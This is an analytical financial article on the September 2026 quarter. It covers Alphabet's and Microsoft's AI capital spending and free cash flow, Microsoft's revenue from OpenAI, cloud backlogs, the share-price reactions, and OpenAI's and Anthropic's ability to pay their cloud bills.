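Alphabet kept its 2026 capex forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion. It spent $132.0 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the December quarter. Free cash flow for the whole year will almost certainly be negative, because avoiding that would require operating cash flow of at least $68 billion in the December quarter, compared with $52.4 billion a year earlier.

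On Alphabet's earnings call, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said only that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027 and promised details on the next quarterly call, according to Huamani (2026) in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Gerut wrote that capex was expected to rise to $300 billion that year but did not say who expected it. 凤凰网 presented a figure above $300 billion as Alphabet's own expectation. Because Ashkenazi gave no figure, the $300 billion is best treated as an outside estimate.

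It is plausible. Alphabet's forecast implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the December quarter, so spending would have to rise only a little further to average $75 billion a quarter in 2027.

Operating cash flow over the twelve months to September was about $179.5 billion. The next table compares capex of $300 billion with what operating cash flow would be if it grew from that level.

| Operating cash flow in 2027, compared with the last twelve months | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
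|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 180 | −120 |
| 15% higher | 206 | −94 |
| 30% higher | 233 | −67 |
| 67% higher | 300 | 0 |

Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps growing at close to that rate, a $300 billion budget would exceed it by $90 billion or more. Alphabet's reserves could cover that gap for one year without new borrowing, but several such years would make the company dependent on investors.

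### Building for signed orders or overspending?

Negative free cash flow could mean that Alphabet is building capacity that customers have already ordered, or that its spending is growing faster than the business can support.

The cloud backlog best supports the more favourable reading, because at least $309 billion of its $561 billion is due to become revenue within 24 months. Operating cash flow before working-capital changes rose 34% from a year earlier, so the existing business is producing more cash. The $145.3 billion of unfinished assets is not yet contributing anything, and some of the cash tied up in inventory should return next year.

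Other figures are less reassuring. In the first nine months of 2026, capex roughly doubled while operating cash flow grew 13%. Capex in the September quarter was $12.2 billion more than the operating income of Google Services, the division that earns most of Alphabet's profit. Growth at Google Search slowed from 19% in the March quarter to 17% in the June quarter and 12% in the September quarter. Purchase commitments rose by $113 billion during the September quarter, while the cloud backlog rose by $47 billion, although many of those purchases will serve Google's own products or orders that customers have yet to place.

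The backlog can justify only the capex that serves cloud customers. Suppose capex averages $300 billion a year over the next two years and half of it, $300 billion in total, is for the cloud business. If running costs are 30% of revenue, the $309 billion of backlog due in that period would leave about $216 billion towards the cost of the new equipment. Some of that revenue will come from existing data centres, so the contribution would be smaller. The equipment will last longer than two years, and the other $252 billion or so falls due later, but Alphabet would still need new orders or renewals to earn a good return.

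The other half has no customer contracts behind it. Alphabet uses that capacity to develop Gemini and run its consumer services, and has to earn the money back through advertising, subscriptions and future cloud sales. The Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to Huamani, but many of them pay nothing. The argument that Alphabet is building to meet demand already under contract is therefore fairly strong for the cloud business and much weaker for the rest of its AI spending.

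## What Microsoft's $10 billion from OpenAI consists of

Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of its total revenue of $92.3 billion, according to Bishop, who took the figure from the company's 10-Q. The revenue came from sales to OpenAI and from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. It excludes any gain on Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which added only $207 million to net income.

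| Item | Quarter ending | Amount | Where Microsoft records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from OpenAI | September 2026 | $10 billion | Revenue |
| Result from the OpenAI stake | September 2026 | +$207 million | Below operating income |
| Result from the OpenAI stake | September 2025 | −$3.1 billion | Below operating income |

Microsoft's net income rose by $8.9 billion from a year earlier to $36.6 billion. The stake accounted for $3.3 billion of that increase, more than its $207 million gain, because it had produced a large loss a year earlier. Microsoft reported net income growth of 32% with the stake and 18% without it. The lower figure is the better guide to how the business performed.

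### What counts as revenue from OpenAI

In its annual filing for the year to June 2026, quoted in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, Microsoft described the equivalent figure as "revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue sharing payments". Azure computing power is almost certainly the largest part, but "commercial arrangements" could also cover storage, networking, technical support and ordinary software subscriptions for OpenAI's staff. The description shows that the total includes revenue sharing payments, but not how large they are. 24matins noted that the details of the $10 billion remain unclear.

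The $10 billion should exclude what other companies pay Microsoft to use OpenAI's models. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of those models through Microsoft's Foundry service and a business that subscribes to Copilot are both Microsoft's customers, with OpenAI as a supplier. The figure therefore measures how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a buyer, and leaves out a good deal of business that uses OpenAI's technology.

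The $10 billion is also revenue rather than cash. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, and Microsoft then recorded another $10 billion of sales to it. OpenAI therefore paid roughly $16 billion during the September quarter, minus whatever it still owed on 30 September. If it still owed $10 billion, for example, it had paid only $6 billion, and the debt had grown by two-thirds in three months. The balance on 30 September is an early sign of whether OpenAI is paying more slowly.

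### Why the mix matters for profit

Microsoft earns a much lower margin on renting out AI chips than on software. It has to buy the chips, house them, power them and replace them after a few years. It also rents some capacity from other data-centre companies, whose prices include their own profit. A customer as large as OpenAI can probably also negotiate a discount.

Nearly all of the revenue share is profit before tax, because Microsoft doesn't have to supply anything more in return. If a ChatGPT subscriber pays OpenAI $20 a month, OpenAI passes about $4 of that to Microsoft at the reported rate of about 20%, even if the subscriber's questions run on Amazon's servers.

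OpenAI once projected more than $13 billion of revenue-share payments for 2026 and 2027 together, most of them to Microsoft, according to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*. That averages about $1.6 billion a quarter. The projection predates the April 2026 amendment, which capped the total, and if OpenAI's sales were rising, the early payments would normally be below the average. It is therefore reasonable to assume that revenue share made up $1 billion to $2 billion of the $10 billion in the September quarter, leaving $8 billion to $9 billion for computing and everything else.

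The next table shows Microsoft's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold) on the $10 billion under two assumed mixes of revenue share and computing sales. It counts all of the revenue share as profit. The margins on computing are also assumptions, because Microsoft does not disclose how much it earns on its sales to OpenAI, as Prior pointed out after the annual filing.

| Assumed margin on computing | $9bn computing, $1bn revenue share | $8bn computing, $2bn revenue share |
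|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 30% | $3.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 50% | $5.5 billion | $6.0 billion |

Doubling the revenue share from $1 billion to $2 billion raises the profit by between $0.5 billion and $0.9 billion. Raising the margin on computing from 10% to 50% adds more than $3 billion in either mix. Knowing the computing margin would therefore improve an estimate of the profit more than knowing the revenue share would, though coverage of the contracts focuses more on the revenue share.

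Microsoft's overall gross margin was 68%, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the results and the earnings call. That is about $63 billion of gross profit. OpenAI supplied 11% of revenue and, on the assumptions in the table, would have supplied 3% to 10% of gross profit. Computing for OpenAI would need a margin of 60% or more to match the company's average. That is unlikely, since Microsoft Cloud earned 66% with high-margin office software included.

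Microsoft's recent results are consistent with this. Revenue rose by $14.6 billion over the year and gross profit by about $9 billion, so Microsoft kept a little over 60 cents of each added dollar as gross profit, compared with an average of 69 cents per dollar of revenue a year earlier. Microsoft attributed the lower cloud margin to Azure's growing share of sales. OpenAI accounts for only part of that shift, because providing AI chips to other customers also costs Microsoft more than providing software.

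### From $6 billion a quarter to $10 billion

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $6.0 billion a quarter in the year to June 2026, so the September quarter's figure was 66% above that average. The increase from the June quarter was probably smaller, because sales were almost certainly rising during the year.

If Microsoft's sales to OpenAI grew at a constant rate, totals of $24.1 billion for the year and $10 billion for the following quarter imply growth of about 24% a quarter. Sales would have been $4.2 billion in the September 2025 quarter, then $5.3 billion, $6.5 billion and $8.1 billion. Actual purchases are less even, since a new data centre can add a lot of revenue at once. But this estimate is a better starting point for comparisons than an even split of the year's total across its four quarters.

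On this path, OpenAI accounted for $5.8 billion, or 40%, of the increase in Microsoft's total revenue over the year. All other revenue grew 12%, compared with 19% for the company as a whole. If OpenAI had spent $6.0 billion in the September 2025 quarter, it would have accounted for 27% of the increase, and other revenue would have grown 15%. Either way, one customer added several percentage points to the growth of a company with more than $300 billion in annual sales.

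Bishop found that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from any one of three older businesses: Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licences and Surface devices. All three belong to the Devices and Consumer division, which had revenue of $15.5 billion. Gaming brought in $5.5 billion a year earlier, according to the data site opencapital.sh, and Xbox revenue has since fallen 2%, which leaves about $10.1 billion for the rest of the division. OpenAI brought in about as much as search, advertising, Windows and devices combined, although the comparison is approximate because Microsoft has changed its product categories since 2025.

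OpenAI is not necessarily the more profitable business. Devices and Consumer earned about $5.4 billion of operating income, a 35% margin, after its research and marketing costs. The $1.9 billion to $6.0 billion estimated for OpenAI is before any such costs, so even at the top of the range the two might earn similar amounts.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue has probably not fallen. Microsoft reported that its AI business had a run rate of $37 billion in March and was growing 123% a year. At that pace, the business would have brought in about $13.8 billion in the September quarter. The $10 billion from OpenAI would be 72% of that, close to the estimate of about 70% for the previous financial year. This calculation assumes that the growth rate held for six more months and that Microsoft counts everything it sells to OpenAI as AI revenue.

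OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue also rose above 10% in the September quarter. Companies have to report their dependence on a single customer if it reaches that share for the full year. If Microsoft's revenue grew 18% to about $392 billion in the year to June 2027, OpenAI would reach 10% with purchases of $39.2 billion, slightly less than four quarters at the September level.

### How much of Azure's growth came from OpenAI?

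Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Azure's revenue rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion, and that this was the first time Microsoft had given a dollar figure for a single quarter of Azure revenue. This implies revenue of about $22.4 billion a year earlier, so Azure added about $10.8 billion.

The figure also allows a rough comparison with Google Cloud's revenue of $30.7 billion. Google Cloud includes the Workspace office software, while Microsoft reports its office software separately from Azure, so Azure's lead in computing services is larger than $2.5 billion. But Google Cloud is growing faster and added $15.6 billion over the year.

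OpenAI accounted for 30% of Azure revenue if everything Microsoft sold to it counted as Azure revenue, and 24% if the $2 billion from the revenue share and other items did not.

OpenAI's share of Azure's growth is harder to estimate because it also depends on how much OpenAI bought a year earlier. The share was at most 93%, and that would require OpenAI to have bought nothing in the September 2025 quarter, when it was already one of Azure's largest customers. The table shows more realistic cases.

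| OpenAI's spending within Azure, September 2025 quarter | Same, September 2026 quarter | OpenAI's part of Azure's $10.8bn increase | Growth of the rest of Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 37% | 41% |
| $4.2 billion | $10.0 billion | 54% | 27% |
| $2.5 billion | $10.0 billion | 70% | 16% |
| $3.4 billion | $8.0 billion | 43% | 32% |

The $6.0 billion case requires OpenAI's purchases to have stayed flat for a year and then jumped, which is unlikely. The $2.5 billion case requires OpenAI to have quadrupled its spending in a year. The $4.2 billion case assumes steady growth, and the last row uses the same estimate but leaves a fifth of OpenAI's money out of Azure in both years. OpenAI therefore probably supplied about half of Azure's growth, and Azure's other customers together increased their spending by roughly 30%.

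An exact answer requires knowing how much OpenAI bought in the September 2025 quarter, how the amounts in both quarters split between computing and revenue share, and whether Microsoft includes the revenue share in Azure. The business highlights in Microsoft's earnings release don't include any of this information.

Microsoft attributed Azure's better-than-expected growth to Foundry, whose revenue more than tripled, and to earning more from ordinary processors. OpenAI was not central to its explanation of the quarter. This is compatible with the estimate above, because analysts had already built OpenAI's known contracts into their forecasts. The surprise could therefore have come from other customers even if OpenAI supplied half of the growth.

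Without OpenAI, Azure would still have grown more than 30%. If demand for Azure continued to exceed supply, as Microsoft said, other customers would have rented some of the chips that OpenAI used. They might have paid more per chip, since few of them buy enough to negotiate terms as good as OpenAI's. The risk for Microsoft is that OpenAI cuts its spending after the shortage ends, or when other AI labs are also cutting theirs.

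### How a loss-making company produced a gain

Microsoft recorded a small gain on its stake in OpenAI even though OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter. This is possible because Microsoft now records its share of the change in OpenAI's net assets, which rise when investors put in more money than OpenAI loses.

Paying employees in shares also adds to a company's reported loss, but it doesn't reduce net assets, because the company gives up no cash or other property. To see how the gain could arise, suppose OpenAI lost $9 billion in a quarter, including $2 billion in shares for employees, and raised $8 billion from investors. Its net assets would fall by the other $7 billion of losses and rise by the $8 billion raised, for a net increase of $1 billion. An owner entitled to 25% of those net assets would record a gain of $250 million, or about $190 million after tax.

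That is close to Microsoft's $207 million, but the example's inputs are invented. A loss of $4 billion with $5 billion of new money gives the same result, as does a loss of $20 billion with $21 billion, so the gain is almost no help in estimating how much OpenAI lost.

The $207 million is also not proof that OpenAI raised money in the quarter, because Microsoft's release labels it only as the "impact from investments in OpenAI". A dilution gain is one possible cause, as in the December 2025 quarter, and gains on OpenAI's own assets are another. Three figures for 30 September would help to separate these causes: the percentage Microsoft held, the stake's book value and the size of any dilution gain. Microsoft held about 25% at the end of June. A lower percentage in September would suggest that OpenAI had issued new shares, while an unchanged one would make a dilution gain unlikely.

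OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft also reduce OpenAI's net assets. If OpenAI recorded the whole $10 billion as an expense for the quarter, a 25% owner's share of that cost would be $2.5 billion before tax. Microsoft's adjusted net income of $36.4 billion excludes its stake in OpenAI, so it includes what Microsoft earned by selling to OpenAI but not Microsoft's share of the losses those purchases helped cause.

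Microsoft has a fair reason for presenting its results this way. If OpenAI had bought the same computing power from Amazon, its losses would have been about the same and Microsoft would not have made the sale. The adjusted figure reflects Microsoft's own operations reasonably well, but it poorly captures what Microsoft gains from the whole relationship.

### Was there another Anthropic gain?

Microsoft's adjusted profit still includes gains and losses on its stake in Anthropic. Another gain like June's $3.2 billion, which added 33 cents to earnings per share according to Axios, would have inflated the 18% growth in adjusted net income.

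Microsoft's headline figures suggest that it did not record a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the September quarter. Operating income was $45.9 billion and adjusted net income was $36.4 billion. At a tax rate of 20%, the rate Microsoft expects for the December quarter, adjusted profit before tax would have been $45.5 billion, so interest, investments and other items outside operating income would have reduced profit by about $0.4 billion. A $3.2 billion gain would fit these figures only if losses elsewhere offset it or the tax rate was about 26%. Any gain on Anthropic was therefore probably small, and the September quarter's adjusted profit, unlike June's, looks like a fairly clean measure of the business.

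Anthropic also matters to Microsoft as a customer. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports, drawing on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, that the company has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $1.7 billion a quarter, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI now brings in.

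### OpenAI's part of the $677 billion backlog

Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier but $1 billion less than in June. The annual growth rate is misleading because the year-earlier figure of $392 billion excludes OpenAI's $250 billion order, which equals 88% of the $285 billion increase. The year-earlier figure for the December quarter is $625 billion, which includes the order. If the backlog stays at $677 billion, annual growth will drop to 8% that quarter.

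OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog, or $281 billion, at the end of 2025. Microsoft has since recorded roughly $25 billion of revenue from OpenAI, if sales followed the steady path estimated earlier. Some of that was revenue share, which probably does not reduce the backlog because it depends on OpenAI's future sales. If OpenAI placed no large new orders, between $256 billion and $281 billion of its commitments would remain, or 38% to 42% of the current backlog.

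The assumption about new orders could be wrong. Microsoft told analysts that it had signed one large Azure commitment in the September quarter, and AlphaSense's summary does not name the customer. If it was OpenAI, OpenAI's share of the backlog would be higher. If the September backlog already included Anthropic's $44.9 billion, Anthropic accounted for about 7% of it, and the two labs together for a little under half.

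Microsoft expects to record only about 30% of the backlog, or $203 billion, as revenue within twelve months. That portion grew 29% over the year, while the part due later doubled, from about $235 billion to $474 billion. OpenAI's $250 billion order probably explains most of the doubling. Even if all of OpenAI's $10 billion a quarter counted towards the order, using it up would take more than six years, and if only $8 billion a quarter counted, it would take nearly eight.

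The new portion due within a year is the more dependable part of the backlog because it depends on capacity Microsoft has built or ordered and on customers' near-term plans. The later portion depends much more on how OpenAI's business develops and whether the two companies renegotiate again.

### Capex below forecast, with free cash flow still positive

Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. About three-quarters of that spending, or $34 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and AI chips.

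Microsoft spent less because other data-centre companies were late in delivering capacity it had agreed to rent, and some of these contracts have moved into the first half of 2027. It lowered its capex forecast for the 2026 calendar year from roughly $175 billion in July to about $170 billion. But it still expects to spend more than $50 billion in the December quarter, and says spending will accelerate in the following six months as the delayed capacity arrives.

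Microsoft's capex figure includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, while Alphabet's $51.4 billion covers only cash payments. The comparable figure for Microsoft is the $39.4 billion it paid for property and equipment.

| $bn | Microsoft, September 2025 quarter | Microsoft, September 2026 quarter | Alphabet, September 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 45.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | 19.4 | 39.4 | 51.4 |
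| Free cash flow | 25.7 | 18.6 | −9.1 |

Microsoft's cash payments for equipment doubled in a year, and Alphabet's roughly doubled. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive because its operating cash flow rose 29%, while Alphabet's fell. If Microsoft had bought the leased assets outright, its free cash flow would have dropped to about $11 billion, still about $20 billion higher than Alphabet's.

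Microsoft spent $10.2 billion on dividends and share buybacks, leaving $8.4 billion of the quarter's free cash flow. It expects free cash flow to remain positive for the year to June 2027. It had not yet borrowed in the debt markets, although management said it would consider further financing on attractive terms. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from lenders and shareholders in the same three months.

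OpenAI's payments are large compared with this cushion. If OpenAI owed the same proportion of its latest quarter's purchases at the end of September as in June, about 74% on the steady growth path, then it owed $7.4 billion and paid Microsoft about $8.6 billion during the quarter, or 46% of Microsoft's free cash flow. If OpenAI had paid nothing while Microsoft kept the same servers running, Microsoft's free cash flow would have been $10 billion, slightly less than it returned to shareholders.

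## After the results: share prices and the AI labs' ability to pay, October to December 2026

Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13% on 29 October, the day after the results. The fall cut its market value from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion, and the Associated Press called it the company's worst trading day in more than 20 years (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in late trading on 28 October (Wheatley, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, 2026), and were up more than 5% at one point (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Shares Jump 5% as Azure Growth Boosts Quarterly Earnings*, 2026).

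Cloud revenue cannot explain why the shares moved in opposite directions. Both companies beat analysts' cloud forecasts, and Alphabet beat them by more.

| | Forecast | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $29.57 billion | $30.71 billion | +3.9% |
| Google advertising revenue | $83.4 billion | $82.0 billion | −1.7% |
| Alphabet's total revenue | $127.9 billion | $127.6 billion | −0.2% |
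| Alphabet's operating income | $43.2 billion | $40.6 billion | −6.0% |
| Azure revenue | $32.32 billion | $33.17 billion | +2.6% |
| Microsoft's total revenue | $90.69 billion | $92.28 billion | +1.8% |
| Microsoft's adjusted earnings per share | $4.73 | $4.89 | +3.4% |

### Search, cash or paper losses?

The $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings is the weakest explanation for the fall in its share price. The loss explains more than half of the earnings miss, but it is less than 2% of the market value that Alphabet lost. If SpaceX was the main cause of the paper loss, investors could have estimated much of it from SpaceX's share price before the results.

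The analyst Luke Lango blamed the cash deficit, writing that Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem and no shortage of demand, Gerut reported. Free cash flow was well below forecasts, but investors had known since July that it was negative, and Alphabet did not raise its 2026 capex forecast in October. In July, when Alphabet reported negative quarterly free cash flow for the first time and raised its capex forecast, the shares were down only about 4% early the next day.

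Search is a better candidate. Its revenue grew 12%, while analysts had expected 15%, a gap worth about $1.7 billion a quarter. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors wrote that investors feared "AI cannibalizing the franchise", meaning that people would get answers from AI without seeing the adverts that pay for Google. But Dan Ives argued that the cloud result "matters more than a lighter Search number".

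By a rough calculation, the missing revenue explains less than half of the fall in Alphabet's value. Before the results, Alphabet was worth about 30 times its annualised profit, excluding the paper loss. At that multiple, permanently losing $6.8 billion of revenue a year would reduce its value by about $200 billion, even if all of that revenue had been untaxed profit. Its value fell by more than $500 billion, so investors must also have become more pessimistic about later years, either about Search's growth or about the cost of building data centres.

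Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, gave three reasons for the slowdown in Search: currency movements, which he said were the largest factor, differences between advertisers' industries, and lower revenue from AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Currency may explain much of the drop from 17% growth in the June quarter, but it explains the missed forecast less convincingly, because analysts could follow exchange rates during the quarter.

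AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search, and Alphabet has not disclosed how much less, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Total queries grew at their fastest rate in five years. Schindler said that most AI Mode queries were ones people would not otherwise have typed into Google.

Even so, the rest could reduce Google's revenue. Suppose 100 ordinary searches earn $100, and people then make 20 searches in AI Mode that earn 30 cents each. If all 20 are additional, Google earns $106. If 11 are additional and nine replace ordinary searches, it earns $97. Schindler's "majority" is true in both cases, so AI Mode could be adding to Google's revenue or reducing it.

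The advertising shortfall also reduced profit. Operating income was $2.6 billion below forecast, and the advertising shortfall and the $1.0 billion charge for EU fines could together explain most of that gap if analysts had not allowed for the fines. Google pays less to the partners that send it traffic when advertising revenue falls, which would offset a little of the lost profit.

The weakness in search was therefore probably the main new information on 28 October, and the cash deficit made it more alarming because Alphabet relies on advertising profits to pay for data centres. A company with ample free cash flow could have a slow quarter in advertising without raising doubts about how it would pay for next year's chips. Microsoft's cash payments for equipment had also doubled, but its free cash flow was positive and it missed none of the forecasts in the table.

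### Amazon, Meta and the November sell-off

Amazon and Meta face much the same costs as Alphabet. Amazon's cloud backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September, slightly more than Google Cloud's $561 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Amazon had also signed about $165 billion of leases that had not started, compared with Alphabet's $130.5 billion. TechSpot reported that Meta, like Alphabet, was planning to sell shares to help pay for its AI projects. The planned $95 billion sale would exceed the $90 billion programme that Alphabet began in June.

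A wider fall in technology shares followed. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes both Alphabet and Microsoft, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. After another drop on 4 December, the index stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua, only 0.5% below its level on 5 November. The index does not show how either company's shares performed, but the worries about financing and returns apply directly to both companies.

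Investors were still willing to finance at least one AI lab. On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but it sold them for $83. Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. This matters to Alphabet and Microsoft because the labs pay part of their cloud bills with investors' money.

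### OpenAI's $10 billion and Microsoft's $10 billion

OpenAI's own revenue in the September 2026 quarter was also about $10 billion, which came from ChatGPT subscribers, businesses and advertisers paying for its products. It is a coincidence that this matches the $10 billion Microsoft earned from OpenAI, mostly by supplying computing power.

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% from about $6.7 billion in the June quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". All these figures come from press reports about what OpenAI told investors.

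OpenAI's adjusted costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, up from $16.8 billion a quarter earlier. Costs rose by about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, but OpenAI still needed more outside money than before.

The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it raises costs to $23.5 billion. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's costs also depends on whether OpenAI counts the part of its sales that it pays to Microsoft as a cost or subtracts it before reporting revenue. The table assumes these payments came to $2 billion, the top of the range estimated earlier.

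| Treatment of OpenAI's costs | Total costs | Microsoft's part | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without share-based pay; revenue share is a cost | $20.9 billion | $10 billion | 48% |
| With share-based pay; revenue share is a cost | $23.5 billion | $10 billion | 43% |
| Without share-based pay; revenue share subtracted from revenue | $20.9 billion | $8 billion | 38% |
| With share-based pay; revenue share subtracted from revenue | $23.5 billion | $8 billion | 34% |

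Microsoft's bill to OpenAI was probably between a third and a half of OpenAI's costs. The share could fall outside that range if the two companies recorded some of OpenAI's purchases in different quarters, or if the adjusted figures leave out other large costs.

OpenAI's customers paid it just enough to cover Microsoft's bill. OpenAI needed roughly another $10.9 billion for its staff, other suppliers and other expenses. A loss is not the same as cash spent, but the comparison shows why Microsoft depends on OpenAI's investors as well as its customers.

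OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was roughly the same at the end of November, although OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing". A steady $50 billion a year would bring in $12.5 billion in the December quarter, 25% more than in the September quarter, because sales were still rising during the September quarter. But if Microsoft's sales to OpenAI kept growing at the 24% a quarter estimated earlier, they would come to $12.4 billion, and OpenAI's revenue would again cover little more than its Microsoft bill.

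Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, and linked the gap to fears of an AI bubble. Much of the gap seems to come from a difference in definition, as Axios reported in October that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. The gap did not reflect lost customers, but investors who had relied on the $70 billion figure had reason to be annoyed.

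OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four quarters of losses at the September rate would come to about $44 billion. OpenAI could cover them by selling about 3.5% of the company at that valuation, or about 7% at half of it, if enough investors agreed to the price. A lower valuation alone would therefore not stop OpenAI from paying Microsoft, but it would be unable to pay if investors refused for a year to buy at any reasonable price.

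### Anthropic's cloud bills

Anthropic is easier to assess because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. Sean reported that its revenue was $17.0 billion in the September quarter, up about 47% from the June quarter. Its computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the gap between their revenues is smaller than it looks.

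In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later these costs were 55% of revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Sean's growth rates imply that the share rose from about 48% in the June quarter to 58% in the September quarter, as costs increased by 77%.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from accounting adjustments that used no cash, according to Blake (2026) in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares. As investors valued the company more highly, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss.

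Anthropic has promised to pay its three main cloud suppliers minimum amounts, whether or not it uses the computers.

| Supplier | Minimum ($bn) | Period | Average a year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | 6.7 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for TPU capacity from several suppliers, including Google.

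These figures help fill a gap in Alphabet's disclosures. Google's $121.3 billion minimum equals about 22% of its $561 billion cloud backlog. The share on 30 September was probably a little lower, because Anthropic had already used some of the contract and the companies amended it in October. They signed the original deal in March 2026, during a quarter in which the backlog grew by $222 billion. If most of the minimum dates from March, Anthropic accounted for about half of that growth.

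Anthropic's minimum payments to Google would be $4.1 billion a quarter if spread evenly. That would be 13% of Google Cloud's revenue in the September quarter and about 42% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs. Actual payments probably started lower and will rise as Google delivers more chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding it Up* that the yearly minimums equal about 4% of Alphabet's total revenue and 2% of Microsoft's, and that neither company had named Anthropic in its 2026 filings with the stock market regulator.

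Anthropic can meet its commitments for now. Of these, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sales raised about $117.6 billion before costs. Together, these sums are more than three and a half times the year's commitments, not counting customer payments.

Anthropic's ability to pay in later years depends on growth. The $69.8 billion averages $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure costs of $9.9 billion in the September quarter. If all of it goes to such costs, Anthropic would need revenue of about $30 billion a quarter to keep them at 58% of revenue. Its September-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up 47% in three months. Reaching $30 billion would take two more quarters at that pace, or about six at 10% a quarter.

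### The charge of circular financing

Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, sell its Claude models to their cloud customers, and compete with it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, described these relationships as a circle of investors, suppliers and rivals. Critics of such arrangements argue that the suppliers are paying for their own sales. With Google and Anthropic, the argument goes like this:

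1. Google buys shares in Anthropic. It bought about $10.0 billion of them under an agreement signed in March 2026. The purchase uses cash but does not reduce Google's profit or its free cash flow.
2. Anthropic pays Google for computing power, perhaps with the same money.
3. Google records these payments as cloud revenue. The rest of the contract appears in its backlog.
4. The growth encourages other investors to pay more for both companies' shares. Google records a paper gain on its stake, and Anthropic finds it easier to raise money for its next order.

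These steps break no accounting rules, and Google does supply the computers. The objection is that investors treat cloud revenue as evidence of customer demand, and a sale is weaker evidence if Google provided the money. Such sales could also disappear once Google stops investing.

The paper gains in the last step are also less certain than they look. Amazon holds all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the two companies use different methods, but the $15.7 billion gap is more than half of Alphabet's net income for the quarter.

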